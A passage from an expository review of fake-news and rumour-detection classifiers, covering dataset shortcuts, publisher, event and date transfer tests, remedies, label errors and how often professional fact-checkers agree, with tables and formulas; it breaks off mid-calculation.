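Fake news classifiers can also learn a shortcut that researchers plant in the training data. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) arranged training sets so that, for instance, false items were mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive, then reversed the pattern in the test set. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was 31 per cent accurate on PHEME, compared with 90 per cent after training on a random sample of the same size. But accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on one news collection from Kaggle and rose on GossipCop. True and false items in the original PHEME data are similar in tone, so the experiment is evidence that DeBERTa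 will use tone when tone predicts the label, but not that classifiers trained on the original data depend on it.

### Why a more capable model may do worse

DistilBERT beats the linear classifier on a random split, so anyone choosing between them on that basis would pick the one that failed on new topics. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that helps explain this. It treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data the rule leaves unexplained. Under this theory, a network gives up a simple shortcut for a more complicated rule only if the improvement in fit outweighs the extra complexity. On ISOT, the style of the text already predicts almost all the labels, so a network would gain almost nothing from learning about truth. The theory also predicts that in some conditions, having less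 data keeps a network from learning complicated, unreliable cues.

Verma's explanation is that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to fit the publishers' style more precisely, but this does not quite match his result. All the true articles in both halves of the topic split come from Reuters, so a program that had learned to recognise Reuters would have classified them as true, whereas DistilBERT flagged about three-quarters of them as fake. It had more likely learned features of Reuters's coverage of American politics that its world news lacks. Verma also left punctuation and digits in DistilBERT's texts but stripped them from the linear classifier's. He argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of house style too, and may have been another cue that did not carry over.

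Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether larger models rely more on shortcuts. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that larger models made fewer errors on average but more on the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one experiment, on photographs of birds whose background usually matches the type of bird, the error on the worst-affected group was 26.6 per cent for a small model and at least 42.4 per cent for models large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Tu and colleagues found the opposite, with larger models doing better on the sentence test designed to defeat the shortcut. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) covers much bigger language models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same examples. All three sizes learned accidental correlations, the smallest most consistently, but there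 was no clear trend with size.

A larger model therefore does not necessarily do worse, since extra capacity may help it learn from counterexamples in the training data. But if the data contains none, as in ISOT, a higher score on the random split is not evidence that a model is better at judging news.

### Checks on other datasets

ISOT is an extreme case, but other datasets have similar faults. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021), found one in the rumour datasets Twitter15 and Twitter16. The first digits of a Twitter post's ID number show roughly when it was posted. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on only the first three digits. On Twitter15 its macro F1 was 80.1 per cent over four labels, where guessing would give about 25 and the best published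 system scored 91.0. On Twitter16 it came close to the best published score.

The date predicts the label because the people who built the datasets collected the different classes at different times, so anything else that changes with time also becomes a clue. No tweet labelled true in either dataset mentions "Clinton" or "Trump". In Twitter16 the word "Steve" is a strong sign of a false rumour, because one false tweet about Steve Jobs appears 12 times verbatim and 5 more times with small changes. A network that takes tweets and replies as input can use all these clues, so high scores on these two datasets, including Bi-GCN's 88 per cent accuracy, need not come from the way rumours spread.

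Thibault and colleagues extended this kind of check to much of the field. They collected 75 datasets and examined 45 in detail, 36 of short claims and 9 of longer texts. For a keyword test, they gave a random forest only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out words such as "the". They flagged a dataset if the random forest scored well above the macro F1 of about 50 per cent expected from guessing. They flagged 6 of the 26 claim datasets they could test and 6 of the 8 collections of longer texts. On ISOT, the random forest scored 91.8 per cent.

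In TruthSeeker2023, a dataset of political tweets, all 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are labelled false, and so are 99.6 per cent of the 10,664 that mention Biden. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to treat a politician's name as a sign of falsehood, which would be a serious fault in a system that moderates political speech.

Their time test used the date or the first digits of the tweet ID, and only 19 datasets had either. The summary table marks 10 of the 19 as failing. The discussion names seven of those, and the other three had scores of only about 62 per cent. ISOT failed with a score of 87.7 per cent, even though Verma found that splitting ISOT by date did not hurt classifiers' performance. Both results can hold because the proportion of false articles in ISOT changes over time, which lets the date predict the label, while the publishers' style stays the same. A classifier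 that relies on style therefore works as well on later articles as on earlier ones.

| Dataset | 40 common words, macro F1 (%) | Date alone, macro F1 (%) | At least 75 per cent of items can be judged with a web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 91.8 | 87.7 | Yes |
| TI-CNN | 89.1 | 78.1 | Yes |
| Twitter16 | 66.4 | 95.9 | No |
| Twitter15 | 62.2 | 85.6 | No |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 66.8 | No dates tested | No |
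| FEVER | 41.3 | No dates tested | Yes |
| LIAR | 39.5 | No dates tested | No |

A dataset that passes these tests may still have problems. Forty words is very few, given that ISOT's classifiers still had an F1 of 0.926 after a thousand words were removed. Neither test detects duplicates or publishers whose articles all share one label.

The last column of the table covers the opposite problem, text that contains too little to support any verdict. Thibault and colleagues found that at least half of the claims could not be judged without a search, and they also asked how many were too vague to judge even with one. For example, the claim that COVID-19 cases "are going up but it's because the testing is going up" may be true of one place and month and false of another. Under what they call a generous standard, a dataset fails if more than a quarter of its claims are too vague even with a search.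 Of 29 claim datasets, 24 failed.

These judgements are uncertain. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 77 per cent of claims, with a kappa of 0.52. A majority vote would not settle the disagreements, because a claim is ambiguous even if only one annotator notices a second possible meaning. The researchers therefore took the midpoint between a strict count, which treats every tied claim as impossible to judge, and a lenient one. Even on the lenient count, many datasets had a large share of claims that nobody could check. For longer texts, the researchers used only an AI annotator, which tended to be more generous than the humans.

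ISOT and LIAR have opposite flaws, which helps explain the gap between their scores. ISOT's articles contain enough information for someone to check them, but a program can predict the label from style alone. Common words in LIAR are almost no help in predicting the label, and many of its statements lack the context PolitiFact's editors relied on. Only five claim datasets met the 75 per cent standard, and four of those, including FEVER, consist of claims that researchers built from Wikipedia or from questions people had typed into a search engine. Such claims tend to be complete and specific, unlike much of what politicians say and people post.

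## Tests on new publishers, events, dates and datasets

The audits found cues that a classifier could mistake for signs of falsehood. Transfer tests measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when the test material has new publishers, events or dates, or comes from another dataset. Each test keeps other conditions the same, which explains much of the disagreement between studies.

### New publishers

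A platform can block a site by name if it already knows the site is unreliable, so Zhou and colleagues argue that the remaining task is to classify sites with few or no ratings. To test this, they used the 2018 edition of NELA-GT, which labels each article with its publisher's rating, and split it so that no site appeared in both the training and test data. They made five such splits, keeping the two labels equally common so that random guessing would be right half the time.

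With titles and full articles as input, RoBERTa's accuracy was 96.9 per cent on a random split and 80.4 per cent on unfamiliar sites. With titles alone, its accuracy fell from 85.2 to 70.4 per cent, and that of logistic regression fell from 77.5 to 67.2 per cent. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between the five divisions. With full articles, RoBERTa scored over 90 per cent on the easiest division and under 60 per cent on the hardest, so a developer who tested only one could have greatly overestimated or underestimated its accuracy on unfamiliar sites.

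The researchers then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that each site still had a single label but the label was unrelated to reliability. RoBERTa scored 95.0 per cent on a random split of this data, so recognising sites is enough to produce nearly all of the original 96.9 per cent. RoBERTa may still have learned something else from the real labels, since its 80.4 per cent on unfamiliar sites is well above guessing.

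That something may have been a resemblance between sites. For each test site s, Zhou and colleagues calculated

similarity score = (distance from s to the nearest training site with the opposite label) / (distance from s to the nearest training site with the same label).

On one distance measure, the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best averaged 11.6, and the ten it classified worst averaged 5.8. Three other measures gave the same ordering. This evidence is partly circular, because the distances come from the representation RoBERTa learned while training to separate the labels. That training alone will tend to place a correctly classified site near other sites with the same label.

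Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, sought the code of 17 published classifiers and tested five. They first deleted about 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites. One classifier, a neural network that used counts of words and word pairs, still had an AUC of 0.97 on a random split of NELA-GT but 0.72 on sites that were not in its training data. Deleting these names does not remove a site's house style, such as the *New York Times*'s custom of calling the president "Mr."

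Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, compared several kinds of change on a much larger dataset. They combined six years of NELA articles, removed duplicates, masked publishers' references to themselves and took fresh labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. This left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. Their classifier was a version of DeBERTa in which they froze most of the weights, so that training could adjust only a small part of the network. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

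MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of unreliable articles that the classifier flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of reliable articles that it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. Guessing gives an MCC of 0, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The classifier in the earlier 100-article example, which was 88 per cent accurate, has an MCC of (16 × 72 − 8 × 4) / √(24 × 20 × 80 × 76), or 0.66.

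On a random split of the new dataset, MCC was only 0.46. When Verhoeven and colleagues held out the publishers with the fewest articles, MCC fell from 0.48 on familiar publishers to 0.37 on the others. It fell much more when they held out publishers by political leaning. For a classifier trained only on centrist and right-leaning publishers, MCC dropped from 0.49 to 0.30 on left-leaning ones. For one trained only on centrist and left-leaning publishers, it dropped from 0.56 to 0.19 on right-leaning ones, which is not much better than guessing.

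Bozarth and Budak found a related bias when they tested five classifiers on articles about the 2016 American election. All five wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative sites more often than articles from credible liberal ones. The gap was 40 percentage points for the classifier with the best F1 (0.42), which looks only at who shared or liked an article, and 10 points for another with an F1 of 0.39. Bozarth and Budak suggest that the training data held too few liberal fake news sites, in which case the classifiers may have learned to treat a conservative outlook as a sign of fake news. They add that some conservative outlets rated as credible may have repeated false stories, in which case some of the apparent errors are errors in the labels. Most of the classifiers also wrongly flagged articles from small credible sites more often than articles from large ones.

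### New events

A dataset can contain many items about the same event, just as it can contain many from the same publisher. The builders of Twitter15 and Twitter16 took claims from fact-checking sites, searched for tweets with the same keywords, and gave all the tweets about one event the same label. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes the largest event in Twitter15, the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 tweets about it are labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. A random split puts some of these tweets in the training set and others in the test set, so a program can label the test tweets correctly by learning to associate "paul walker" with the label "true". Some tweets appear word for word in both sets.

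Wu and Hooi tested eight programs, including Bi-GCN and BERT, on random splits and on splits in which no event appeared in both the training and test data. When events were separated, the highest average accuracy over 20 runs fell from 89.2 to 42.8 per cent on Twitter15, from 90.2 to 44.3 on Twitter16, and from 69.2 to 43.4 on a balanced sample of PHEME. Each dataset had four labels in nearly equal numbers, so guessing would give about 25 per cent.

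Performance fell less on PHEME, probably because journalists had labelled its posts one at a time, which weakens the link between an event's keywords and the label. But PHEME is poor evidence about new events in general, because it covers only nine events and five of them account for 96 per cent of the posts.

Labelling by event also produces wrong labels that reward programs for learning keywords. The fact-checking site Snopes had rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because its image was fake. The keyword search then found a tweet that linked to a genuine Reuters photograph of the same subject, and the tweet went into Twitter15 as false. A program that had learned the keywords would score better on this tweet than one that recognised the photograph as genuine.

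Some shortcuts remain even when events are separated. Twitter16's builders combined tweets from several earlier collections to balance the labels, and every tweet from one collection is labelled true. These tweets also drew fewer replies and reposts than most. Wu and Hooi gave a random forest only two numbers per tweet, the count of replies and reposts and the period over which they arrived. With the events separated, it was right 55.6 per cent of the time on Twitter16, more than any of the eight programs. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it scored 26.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. A program that reads the propagation graph could still do well on new events in Twitter16 by recognising which collection a tweet came from.

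### New dates

In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) trained classifiers on the oldest 70 per cent of posts in four rumour datasets, validated them on the next 10 per cent and tested them on the newest 20 per cent. They used only two labels, rumour and non-rumour, which meant keeping about half the tweets in Twitter15 and Twitter16. In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from entirely separate periods, so splitting all the posts by date would have left mostly one class in the test set. For these two datasets, they split each class by date separately and then merged the parts.

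They also counted how many test posts could be turned into a training post by changing, adding or deleting at most about 20 characters. Their counts of BERT's correct and incorrect answers let readers calculate its accuracy with and without these near-copies.

| Dataset | Random split (%) | Random split, near-copies left out (%) | Chronological split (%) | Always the more common label, chronological split (%) |
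|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 91.9 | 89.5 | 57.4 | 64.9 |
| Twitter16 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 58.5 | about 50 |
| PHEME | 87.1 | 86.1 | 74.1 | 58.7 |
| Weibo | 93.0 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 50.4 |

On the newest Twitter15 posts, BERT did worse than a program that always gave the more common label. Its score of 58.5 per cent on Twitter16 comes from only 82 posts, too few to tell whether it did better than guessing. BERT kept some of its ability on PHEME and nearly all of it on Weibo.

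After a random split, 35 of the 149 test posts on Twitter15 and 26 of the 83 on Twitter16 were near-copies of training posts, and BERT classified 60 of these 61 correctly. Removing the near-copies still leaves most of the difference between the splits. Without them, BERT's accuracy on the random split of Twitter15 is 89.5 per cent, 32 points above its score on the newest posts. Two tweets about Paul Walker can share his name and a label without being copies, and BERT can classify them correctly from the name alone.

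The four datasets contain more than the text of the original post, and a program that also used the replies might cope better with new rumours. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*. In this test, which used all four labels on the Twitter datasets, the score of Bi-GCN, which uses the network of replies, fell from 83.8 to 41.5 per cent on the newest Twitter15 posts and from 85.4 to 48.9 per cent on the newest Twitter16 posts. On Weibo, the score of a transformer that reads the post and its comments in order fell only from 95.5 to 94.6 per cent.

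The comments on Weibo posts appear to reveal whether a rumour is true. When the researchers gave the transformer only the comments, without the original posts, it was still right 93.8 per cent of the time on the newest rumours. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "truth".

The same study relates accuracy to the vocabulary that the training and test sets have in common. It measures the overlap as

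IoU = (number of different words found in both sets) / (number of different words found in either set).

The correlation between this overlap and BERT's accuracy was 0.87 across datasets and splits. Some of that correlation comes from comparing unlike datasets, since Twitter15 and Twitter16 have both the least overlap and the most labels. Accuracy can also differ widely between splits with similar overlap. On a second Weibo dataset, training on old posts and testing on new ones gave an overlap of 20.9 per cent and an accuracy of 73.8 per cent. Training on new posts and testing on old ones gave an overlap of 21.8 per cent and an accuracy of 89.8 per cent.

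### Why some new events and dates do no harm

Classifiers of news articles often still perform well under changes that make rumour classifiers fail. Verhoeven and colleagues trained DeBERTa on articles that did not mention COVID-19. Its MCC was 0.43 on other articles of that kind and 0.46 on articles that did mention COVID-19. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on data from 2018, tested it on each month of 2019, and found no clear relation between accuracy and the time elapsed. Verma's split of ISOT by date did not hurt performance either.

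The difference probably lies in what determines the label. In these article collections, each article takes its label from its publisher, and the same publishers keep writing after the cut-off date or when a new event occurs. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, the label comes from the event, and a split by event or date keeps the test events out of the training data, so classifiers lose more performance.

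| Held out for the test | What training and test material still share | Result on familiar and on new material |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in NELA-GT, 2018 | Events, dates and topics | Accuracy 96.9 and 80.4% |
| Articles on COVID-19 | Publishers | MCC 0.43 and 0.46 |
| Events in Twitter16 | Tweeters and source collections | Accuracy 90.2 and 44.3% |
| Newest posts in Twitter16 | Source collections | Accuracy 94.0 and 58.5% |
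| Newest posts in Weibo | Types of account behind each label | Accuracy 93.0 and 89.4% |

The Weibo rumour dataset is a useful check on this explanation because its labels depend on where the posts came from, with mainstream media supplying all of them except the false rumours. Later posts cover different subjects but keep this link between source and label, and BERT lost only 3.6 points on them. PHEME, whose posts were labelled separately, falls between Weibo and the two Twitter datasets, as the explanation would predict.

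In *It's about Time*, Mu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that changes over time do more harm in small datasets. Performance did fall most on the two smallest datasets, but those are also the two with labels assigned by event, so the results don't distinguish between the explanations. Of the larger two, Weibo has about 1,100 fewer posts than PHEME, yet BERT lost 3.6 points on Weibo and 13 on PHEME, which suggests that size is not the only cause.

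Time eventually affects article classifiers too. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on one year and tested on the others, MCC fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on average, with the loss concentrated in distant years. A classifier trained on 2020 scored 0.47 on other articles from that year, 0.45 on 2022 and 0.34 on 2017. The collection's list of publishers also changed over the years, and the scores closely follow how many publishers the training and test years share. Bozarth and Budak found that two classifiers based on words did worse on later articles than on a random split. A third, based on style, had an AUC of 0.82 on later articles and 0.80 on the random split.

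A small drop in performance on a new event or a later date does not show that a classifier can judge new claims. The drop may be small only because the test kept the same publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues' classifier also started from a lower score than most, which left less room for a drop. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on familiar material was never above 0.56, whereas RoBERTa's 96.9 per cent accuracy on balanced data corresponds to an MCC of about 0.94.

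### New datasets

A test on a second dataset changes the publishers, events, collection method and often the meaning of the labels at once. It resembles real use more closely than the other tests do, but a low score is harder to explain.

In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019) trained four kinds of classifier on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. The first dataset contained 20,800 articles from a Kaggle competition. The second was LIAR, reduced to the statements that PolitiFact had rated True, False or Pants on Fire. The third, AMT, paired 240 true stories with false versions that paid workers wrote in a journalistic style. The fourth, Buzzfeed, contained 91 false stories that had been popular on Facebook and 91 true ones.

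The best classifier on the Kaggle articles was right 97.7 per cent of the time on a random split of those articles, 62.8 per cent on LIAR, 48.3 per cent on AMT and 35.2 per cent on Buzzfeed. False statements make up 63.4 per cent of this version of LIAR, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored slightly higher there than the classifier did. The classifiers trained on LIAR itself reached at most 65.3 per cent on it.

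On Buzzfeed, all four classifiers trained on Kaggle did worse than guessing, scoring between 31 and 40 per cent, so some of the cues that go with false news in Kaggle must go with true news in Buzzfeed. A linear classifier trained on LIAR appeared to transfer well, scoring 78.5 per cent on Kaggle compared with 63.6 per cent on LIAR. The other three classifiers trained on LIAR scored between 46 and 49 per cent on Kaggle, so the linear classifier's higher score was probably an accident of that combination of classifier and datasets.

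These datasets differ in subject and length as well as origin. In *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, Hoy and Koulouri (2022) therefore chose four collections of political news from about the same period. They combined five ways of representing a text with six learning algorithms and averaged the results of all 30 combinations.

| Training dataset | Average accuracy on the same dataset (%) | Average accuracy on the other three (%) |
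|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95 | 52 |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | 86 | 52 |
| Kaggle competition | 90 | 36 |
| FakeNewsNet, 422 articles | 54 | 54 |

These figures probably overstate how badly classifiers trained on one collection of political news perform on another, because the labels of the Kaggle competition data look inverted. Hoy and Koulouri count 10,413 of its articles as true and 10,387 as false, and Janicka and colleagues give the same two numbers the other way round. In Hoy and Koulouri's analysis of influential words, "Mr", "Ms" and "York" pointed towards false in this dataset, although "Mr" and "York" suggest the *New York Times*. "Hillary" and "2016" pointed towards true, the opposite of their role in Kaggle Fake or Real.

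If the labels were inverted, the classifiers trained on this dataset would have been right about 64 per cent of the time on the others, because every wrong answer would become a right one. The two averages of 52 per cent would also change, because each included the competition data as one of its three test sets. Another was FakeNewsNet, on which even classifiers trained on FakeNewsNet barely beat guessing. The safest reading is that accuracy fell by about 25 points where the labels are least trustworthy, and that the reported drop of 54 points is probably an artefact.

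Hoy and Koulouri (2025) ran a better test in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*. They trained classifiers on about 21,000 pages from the 2020 and 2021 editions of NELA, with at most 285 pages from any one site, and took the labels from publisher ratings. They tested the classifiers on links that people had shared on Facebook and that professional fact-checkers had judged individually. Each test sample had 500 true and 500 false articles.

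A fine-tuned BERT scored 100 per cent (rounded) on held-out NELA pages but 68 per cent on the Facebook links. A small fine-tuned Llama language model, with a billion parameters, fell from 100 per cent to 71, and a plain neural network using weighted word counts fell from 99 to 70. The perfect scores are less surprising because the researchers kept all the text on each page, which would include menus and other text repeated across a site, and split the pages at random, which put pages from the same site in both the training and test sets.

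Llama's 29-point drop came both from the new publishers and stories and from a change in the question, from whether a site is unreliable to whether an article is false. This test cannot separate the two effects. Many articles on unreliable sites are accurate, so even a program that recognised every unreliable site would make mistakes on the Facebook links. Llama's errors fit this explanation, since it caught 95 per cent of the false articles but also flagged 53 per cent of the true ones. Articles that reach a fact-checker tend to look doubtful whether or not they are true, so a classifier trained to recognise doubtful sites would flag many of them.

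### Remedies

Measures of style could replace particular words, which may tie a classifier to its training data. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* also uses features of the web page, such as its markup and advertising. Bozarth and Budak tested a published classifier with such features, probably this one, since it is the only one in their review that uses web markup. In the original test, on a random split, its accuracy was 86 per cent. On sites absent from its training data, Bozarth and Budak measured an accuracy of 75 per cent and an AUC of 0.69, compared with an AUC of 0.92 on sites it had trained on. Page layout can identify a publisher just as vocabulary can, so the classifier still had information about the source after topic words were removed.

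Classifiers based on style alone lose less accuracy on new sites than those based on words, but mainly because they start lower. In Bozarth and Budak's tests, the AUC of a style classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on unfamiliar sites in the election data, while that of the word-based network fell from 0.97 to 0.72 on NELA-GT. The two results come from different datasets, but they don't suggest that the style classifier is much better on new sites. Its advantage is that its score on a random split overstates its performance on new sites by less.

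Style-based classification did slightly better in Hoy and Koulouri's later study. A classifier that used 34 measures of vocabulary, grammar and punctuation was right 89 per cent of the time on NELA and 73 per cent on the Facebook links, two points better than Llama. On those links, it was equally accurate for true and false articles. A platform that wanted to avoid flagging true stories would have good reason to prefer it to Llama.

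The researchers then added four features meant to capture the motive for publishing fake news: the number of advertisements on the page, links to other sites, links to Facebook and links to Twitter. Accuracy on the Facebook links rose from 73 to 74 per cent. They report that the gain is statistically significant, but their test compares ten versions of each classifier trained on largely the same pages and tested on samples of the same links. The test shows that the gain is consistent on this material, but it is much weaker evidence that the gain would appear on another set of articles.

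Janicka and colleagues' results give reason not to expect much from style in general. The classifiers that fell from 97.7 per cent to about the level of guessing used no individual words as features, only 279 measures of word categories, grammar, readability and subjectivity. In the Kaggle data, false articles were harder to read and used fewer past-tense verbs, but neither difference appeared in the other three datasets. Differences in style between two groups of websites may not distinguish true stories from false ones by other writers.

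Wu and Hooi's remedy is to use other posts by the account that posted a rumour. Their program summarises the style of those posts and adds the summary to its representation of the rumour. When no event appeared in both the training and test data, it reached 61.8 per cent on Twitter15, 64.9 on Twitter16 and 46.3 on PHEME, which is 19.0, 20.6 and 2.9 points above the best of the eight earlier programs. The gains on the two Twitter datasets are large, but the split leaves the same accounts on both sides, and Wu and Hooi found that most accounts in Twitter15 post under only one label. The program may therefore have learned which accounts go with which label, just as RoBERTa learned which sites do. An account's track record is legitimate evidence when the account is known, but it cannot help with a new one. A fair test of the remedy would hold out accounts as well as events.

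There is better evidence that more varied training data helps. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their test on unfamiliar publishers but trained on only the most prolific publisher in each rating category, which still gave them hundreds of thousands of articles. The gap between MCC on familiar and unfamiliar publishers rose from 0.1 to 0.5, then shrank as they added a second and third publisher per category. The number of publishers therefore mattered far more than the number of articles. This may also explain why classifiers trained on ISOT, whose true articles all come from one publisher, transfer so badly.

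Training on more publishers reduced the gap but did not make the classifier accurate. With all the training publishers included, its MCC on unfamiliar ones was 0.37. This would be an accuracy of about 68 per cent if the two classes were equally common and the classifier did equally well on both. That is close to the results on the Facebook links.

A classifier with that accuracy could still be useful if its users knew which of its verdicts to trust. RoBERTa did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. But users can't identify those sites with Zhou and colleagues' similarity score, because calculating it requires the new site's label, which the classifier is supposed to supply. The researchers also tried to train a model that directly reduced the distances between sites, but in early experiments it was not significantly better on unfamiliar sites.

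Zhou and colleagues used RoBERTa to classify unfamiliar sites by the majority verdict over all of each site's articles. It labelled 85 per cent of the sites correctly, compared with 69 per cent for always giving the more common label. It did worse on sites with fewer than 100 articles, which a user can check in advance. Newly launched sites will usually have fewer than that.

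## How label errors and rare falsehoods limit what a score means

A transfer test uses different material but still scores a program by how often its answers match the labels, so the meaning of the score depends on how many labels are correct. The program's usefulness to a platform would also depend on the base rate, the share of false items among the posts it has to judge.

### Scoring a system against imperfect labels

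Suppose there are two labels, true and false. Let a be the system's true accuracy, the share of claims it judges correctly, and let q be the share of labels that are correct. The system's answer matches the label if both are right. It also matches if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If the system's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels, then

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

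A perfect system has an a of 1, so it scores q, the label ceiling. A system that guesses scores 50 per cent whatever q is, and wrong labels pull all other scores towards 50 per cent.

Agreement between checkers gives an estimate of q, which nobody can measure directly without knowing the right answers. Two equally good checkers who make independent mistakes agree on q² + (1 − q)² of claims. If they agree on 80 per cent, then q = (1 + √0.6) / 2, or about 0.887, so each checker is right on about 89 per cent of claims. A perfect system would also score about 89 per cent against either checker's labels. By the first formula, a system that scored 85 per cent would be right on about 95 per cent of claims, and so more accurate than the checker who supplied the labels.

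The independence assumption fails for a system trained on the checkers' verdicts. Suppose a language model judges claims exactly as well as the checkers do, so that it would normally score 80 per cent. If its training data contains the published verdicts on 60 per cent of the test claims, and it repeats them, it scores 100 per cent on those claims and 80 per cent on the rest, or 92 per cent overall, which is above the ceiling. It is no more accurate than before, because the verdicts it repeats are right only 89 per cent of the time, the same as its own judgments. Contamination can also inflate a score without taking it above the ceiling. If the training data contained only 20 per cent of the verdicts, the model would score 84 per cent.

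*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examines 1,749 items from tests of programs that judge whether a document supports a statement. It reports that 117 items (6.7 per cent) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1 per cent) were ambiguous, for example because the verdict depended on how a number was rounded. Against these labels, a perfect system would score 93 per cent if it matched every ambiguous label and 84 per cent if it matched none.

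Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items also changed the ranking of the models. Independent label errors would do this only by chance, since under the formula a more accurate system always gets a higher score if most labels are correct. Either some models shared more of the labels' mistakes than others did, or the models were too close in accuracy for the ranking to mean much.

*NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reports, found similar problems in labels from domain experts. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had called false. In 60 per cent of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was identifiably ambiguous. For example, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Scoring the AI judge against the experts' labels would have counted its verdict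 on every one of these claims as an error.

### How often professional fact-checkers agree

In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact with 325 by the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, and the two organisations agreed on 49 of them (64 per cent), according to *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025). *FACTors* also cites a comparison of five Brazilian fact-checking organisations during the 2022 presidential election, in which 97 of 142 overlapping checks agreed (68 per cent).

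Much of this disagreement is over degree. An early draft of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, which led to headlines about fact-checkers who could not agree on what was true. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that the draft contained no statement that one organisation had rated entirely true and the other entirely false. The draft had divided each scale in the middle, with PolitiFact's Half True and the *Post*'s Two Pinocchios on the true side. A statement that PolitiFact rated Half True and the *Post* rated Three Pinocchios therefore counted as a contradiction, although the ratings are neighbours. Reducing LIAR's six labels to two creates the same problem, because a small difference in judgement at the dividing line reverses the label.

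In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a program to match claims in 11,639 Snopes articles with claims in 10,710 PolitiFact articles, and found matches for 749 Snopes claims. The two organisations gave the same rating to 69.6 per cent of these, or 74.2 per cent after the researchers merged "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false". The researchers then read the 228 pairs whose original ratings differed.

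| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories, such as "satire" and "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, with one real contradiction in 749 pairs. That figure is the right measure of whether the two organisations dispute each other's facts, but it overstates label quality. Snopes rated a claim about a 21 per cent pay rise for members of Congress False, while PolitiFact rated a similar claim Mostly False because Congress had increased members' office budgets. If a classifier were scored on exact ratings, either answer would be wrong according to one of the two organisations. They gave the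 same rating in 75 per cent of pairs when only the 57 that were actually about different claims are excluded.

The researchers read only the pairs that disagreed, so some of the agreeing pairs may also have been about different claims that both happened to be false. Such coincidences are common when most verdicts are "false". Two checkers who each called a random 80 per cent of claims false would agree on 68 per cent of them.

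*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and the *Washington Post*'s ratings of statements that Donald Trump made as president. For 109 statements that both had rated, the ratings correlated at only 0.45. The two organisations agreed almost perfectly on the worst statements, but the number of Pinocchios that the *Post* gave to statements PolitiFact called Half True seemed random. For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land. The correlation would probably have been higher if the sample had included true statements.

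The same study reports almost complete agreement on whether a statement was true or false at all. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems because the *Post*'s database contained only false and misleading statements. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, one appeared in the database, but the *Post* may never have checked some of the other 63. In a smaller but more direct comparison, Snopes had checked 8 of 100 PolitiFact statements and FactCheck.org had checked 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of them was true.

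### What agreement can prove

Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether this kind of agreement shows that fact-checkers are right. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat several facts in a statement as one and rate predictions about future events. They argued that both practices assume facts are never open to interpretation. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and presented a study that found a high level of consistency. According to Poynter, her work on campaign advertisements had treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. Doing so removes the disagreements that Lim counted.

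Uscinski (2015) answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. The logic of this objection is sound, and a small change to the earlier calculation shows how much it matters. If two equally accurate checkers agree on a share A of two-label claims and are wrong together on a share w, each is right on

(A − w) + (1 − A) / 2.

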